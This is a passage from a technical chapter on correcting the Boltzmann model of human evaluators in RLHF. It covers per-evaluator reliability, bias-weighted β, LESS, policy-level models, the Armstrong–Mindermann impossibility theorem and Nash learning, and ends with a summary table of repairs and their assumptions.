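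## Correcting or replacing the Boltzmann model

A developer who suspects that evaluators keep making the same mistake has to change the model of how they choose. The smallest change keeps the Boltzmann rule and lets β vary between people or comparisons. Larger changes replace the rule, learn it from data, or drop the idea that one score explains the choices. Every change adds an assumption that the comparisons can't confirm, and most have little support from real preference data.

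### A separate β for each evaluator

Some evaluators read both answers carefully and others click at random. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each evaluator's reliability together with the rewards. Their model gives evaluator s a personal β:

P(s chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s)[R(A) − R(B)]))

β(s) is 1 for a reliable evaluator, 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who tends to pick the worse option. If one evaluator chooses A over B 73% of the time and another does so 56% of the time, their log-odds are 1 and 0.25. When the same ratio of four to one appears on every pair, a difference in β explains it. The algorithm alternates between estimating every β from the current rewards and estimating the rewards from the current βs. An evaluator with a β near zero has little influence on the rewards.

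As with a single β, evaluators' choices don't determine the scale of the rewards, which Shejole and colleagues fix by convention. The choices don't determine the sign either, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. Choosing a sign requires assuming that evaluators are right more often than wrong.

They tested the method on questions with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people was older. The method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. This dataset already excluded workers who had failed easy test questions, which may explain the small gain. In the other dataset, 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages, and accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%. The advantage was much larger when the researchers added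 fake workers, up to 44% of the total, who guessed, always chose the same side of the screen or gave reversed answers. The plain model then got substantially worse, while methods with a personal β held up best.

Estimating a separate β for each person takes many answers from that person. The workers in the reading study judged about 19 pairs each. If a worker's β were 1 and the options in each pair differed in reward by 1, an estimate of β from 19 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.5, even if the rewards were known exactly.

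The model also assumes that everyone shares one reward. Evaluators who don't care about clean patches make the same choices as evaluators who care but guess, so the fit would set their β to zero and give their choices no weight. Someone who disliked what the majority liked would get a negative β, and their choices would count as evidence for the majority's reward.

A personal β can't remove a bias that all evaluators share either. If everyone gives a bonus for a confident tone, β(s) multiplies the bonus along with the return, and the learned reward still includes it. Shejole and colleagues compared their method with two older models that give bias its own term. FactorBT models how answers depend on irrelevant features of the task, such as an option's position on the screen, and BARP adds a bonus for options from a particular group, which can differ between evaluators. The learner can then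 leave the bias term out of the reward. This is safe for screen position, which nobody values, but for length or tone the developer has to decide how much of the bonus is bias.

### A lower β where bias is likely

Horter and colleagues vary β by comparison. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the evaluator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(k[D − θ]))

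where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On their simulated labels, which favoured the biased answer three to one, a small language model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With the variable β, it did so 67.6% of the time. When the labels were evenly split, the rates were 47.9% with the fixed β and 82.7% with the variable one.

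The improvement depends on β varying with the evaluator's choice. Suppose three out of four evaluators choose the biased answer. With β = 1, the best fit puts that answer 1.1 units ahead. If β fell to 0.1 for every label on the question, the lead would grow to 11 units, because noisier evaluators need a larger gap to produce the same split. But if β is 0.1 for labels that favour the biased answer and 0.9 for the others, the unbiased answer comes out 1.7 units ahead.

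A β that depends on the choice can't describe how people make that choice. The method is better understood as a filter, in which the judge's verdict can outweigh three labels out of four. The learned reward therefore reflects what the judge rates as unbiased. Results closely followed the judge's accuracy. The correct-answer rate rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

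Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides explicit feedback, but defend their method as limited to errors that psychologists have long studied. Their test questions had known correct answers, but a judge would have much less evidence for deciding whether an evaluator's preference for a warm tone was a bias.

### Similar options

The Boltzmann rule gives too much probability to groups of near-identical options, as in the example of the red and blue buses. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct this by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to everything on offer:

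P(A) is proportional to exp(R(A)) / [s(A, A) + s(A, B) + s(A, C) + …]

Here s(A, B) measures how similar the features of A and B are. If s is 1 for identical options and 0 for unrelated ones, each bus has a total similarity of 2 and the car has a total of 1. The car keeps half the trips, and each bus gets a quarter.

To test this on people, Bobu and colleagues showed one group a route passing an obstacle on the left and an equally long route on the right, along with a plainly worse route as an attention check. Of those who chose between the two good routes, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first. The Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% would now go left, and LESS predicted no change. In the experiment, 41% went left. Only 37 people were in the second group, so the margin of error is about 16 points, and the result only just rules out the Boltzmann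 prediction.

LESS needs a measure of similarity that matches how people see the options, and it didn't always help in tests. In one, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of other possible movements. LESS generally gave more consistent results across samples for single demonstrations, but the Boltzmann rule was more consistent when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations.

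For ordinary RLHF comparisons between two options, LESS reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The options' similarity totals, s(A, A) + s(A, B) and s(B, B) + s(B, A), are equal, so they cancel. LESS was built for demonstrations, but it could matter when evaluators pick the best of several responses.

Bakshi and colleagues found extra decisiveness in comparisons between versions of the same chatbot. Accounting for it requires another correction, in which the noise on similar options is correlated. With Thurstone's normal noise, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective β by 1/√(1 − ρ), so their factor of 1.37 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47.

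### Consistent mistakes

The Boltzmann rule treats every choice as a fresh draw, but people often repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. A Boltzmann model that knows the reward still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with probability

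P(π) proportional to exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Each observed action then makes policies that include it more likely, so the model soon predicts route A.

They tested the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The Boltzmann rule predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although it adapted to each player within a single game of less than three minutes.

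These tests assumed that the reward was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward learning to future work. When the reward must be learned, the choice of model might change how much repeated choices reveal about it. Suppose we don't know which route the commuter prefers, the preferred route is better by 1, and β is 1. If each day's choice is independent, four trips on route A make the odds 55 to 1 that the commuter prefers it. If the commuter chose a route once and then kept to it, four trips are no more informative than one, and the odds are only 2.7 to 1.

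The same reasoning would apply to an evaluator who prefers bulleted answers out of habit and labels hundreds of pairs. Those labels would count for far less than hundreds of independent ones, so the developer would learn more by hiring new evaluators. But if all the evaluators shared the habit, the learned reward would still be higher for bulleted answers.

### Learning the biases from data

A learner could infer how people make decisions while inferring what they want, instead of assuming a decision rule. The potential benefit is large, since Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's choices, if the bias is modelled correctly, can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational person's choices.

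Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases of simulated demonstrators on small grids. They used a neural network to represent the demonstrator's planner, the procedure that turns a reward and an environment into behaviour. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and others gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers trained the network in two ways. In the first, they trained it on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. In the second, they trained it to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted it while also learning the unknown rewards.

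| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward achieved |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators are optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, close to optimal at the start | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, but the neural network introduced error. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning model achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

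The last row of the table shows a more basic problem, which is that a human model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what people want. Without a starting point, the learner recovered an almost useless reward, yet it predicted demonstrators' actions better than the version with one. On new grids, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with a starting point.

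### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because we can define a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. More observations can't help, because the theorem applies even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, an AI also can't choose a safe compromise, because the shortfall of any policy is at least half the largest possible under some compatible reward.

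Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they show that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and maximises it.
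- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and minimises it.

The proof compares the complexity of each explanation with that of the behaviour. Any planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so a program for them needs only a short addition to output the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. The three absurd explanations are close to this minimum because each consists of the behaviour plus a few extra instructions.

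If the true explanation of a person's behaviour is that they are fairly good at getting what they want, the same behaviour could also come from someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, so a learner that relied on simplicity would have no reason to prefer the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to define what counts as irrational, and cultures and individuals disagree about that. The results depend on the programming language too, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short.

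### How far the theorem applies to comparisons

The theorem also covers RLHF, because choosing between two clips is a form of behaviour. The human model takes the place of the planner. A choice rule that ignored returns and reproduced the recorded choice frequencies would fit any reward, and a Boltzmann evaluator with β = 1 makes the same choices as one with β = −1 and the negated reward.

Comparisons make the problem easier in practice. Evaluators who judge finished clips don't need to plan, the learner knows which options they had, and they are told to pick the better one. It would be strange to conclude that they all picked the worse one on purpose. But that judgment comes from what we already believe about people, not from their choices.

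More plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. An evaluator who chooses confident answers may like the tone or be misled by it, and both explanations are simple. Asking the evaluator doesn't fully settle which is right, because the answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't justify. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption, and weaker ones can also work:

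- **Known rewards for some tasks.** An evaluator's answers to questions with agreed answers reveal their biases, and the learner corrects for these elsewhere. This assumes that people make the same mistakes on other questions. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks.
- **Evaluators close to rational.** This rules out the opposite reward, but a learner that relied on it heavily would treat a large shared bias as a preference.
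- **Knowledge of how a person reaches a decision.** In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in poker. If she did so by calculating the odds from her cards, she wants the money. If she read her opponent's confidence and expected to lose, she wants him to win. This method requires us to know what the steps in her thinking mean.
- **Knowledge of how a person learns.** Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone learn from experience. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall goes to zero, the choices reveal the best action but not how much better it is. If the person's choices converge to the Boltzmann rule, the observer can recover the size of the differences too. These results concern actions rather than comparisons.

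Known answers are probably the most practical of these options for RLHF. Fact-checks and matched pairs can supply them, but someone still has to decide that tone shouldn't count.

### Doing without a single score

The repairs described so far all keep a reward function. If evaluators' choices are cyclic, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can fit them. A developer can instead use a general preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will choose. The log-odds of choosing A over C then don't have to equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C.

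Such a model can give each response two numbers. If A has a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂, the log-odds of A over B are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. This flexibility means there is more to learn. With 100 responses, a model that scores each one separately has 99 differences to estimate, while an unrestricted preference model has 4,950 pairs.

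A developer then needs something to optimise. One option is Nash learning, which searches for a policy that no other policy would usually beat. In the example where 60% of people prefer X to both Y and Z, this policy always chooses X, whereas standard RLHF chooses Y.

When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy is a mixture of responses. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 80% of the time. The Nash policy then produces A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against this mixture, each response wins half its comparisons.

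The objective is the share of comparisons won against the strongest opponent, rather than return. The two agree if all the choices reflect one reward and the policy can produce any response with certainty, because the response with the highest return then beats every other. They can disagree when outcomes are partly random, even if evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule perfectly.

In the example where quick wiping ends in disaster a fifth of the time, its expected return is −1.2, so the robot should do nothing. But at β = 1, evaluators choose the good outcome over the safe one 73% of the time and almost never choose the disaster. Quick wiping therefore wins 58% of comparisons with doing nothing, and Nash learning selects it because a disaster counts as one lost comparison, however bad it is.

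Nash learning directly optimises for a response that a majority would choose over any alternative, provided the preference model is accurate. If the developer instead wants to maximise people's average utility, it can fail whenever a minority cares much more than the majority, as with the students who need a Pell Grant. It also keeps any bias in the comparisons.

### Matching repairs to failures

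The table includes repairs from earlier sections as well as the ones above.

| Failure | Closest repair | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluators guess | A separate β for each evaluator | Everyone shares one reward |
| Accidental errors on easy pairs | A lapse rate in the choice rule | The lapse rate is about right |
| Known biases affect some answers | A lower β for suspect labels | The judge can recognise the bias |
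| A shared taste for length or tone | A separate bias term | How much of the taste is bias |
| Near-copies among three or more options | LESS | The similarity measure matches people's |
| One person repeats the same mistake | A distribution over policies (untested for reward learning) | People differ in their mistakes |
| Evaluators judge the quality of decisions | A regret-based model | Evaluators know the best behaviour |
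| Evaluators can't see or understand everything | A model of their beliefs | The modelled beliefs are accurate enough |
| Evaluators want different things | Distributional preference learning, which detects the problem but doesn't settle it | Someone can decide whose preferences count |
| Preferences run in cycles | A general preference model with Nash learning | Winning comparisons is the right goal |
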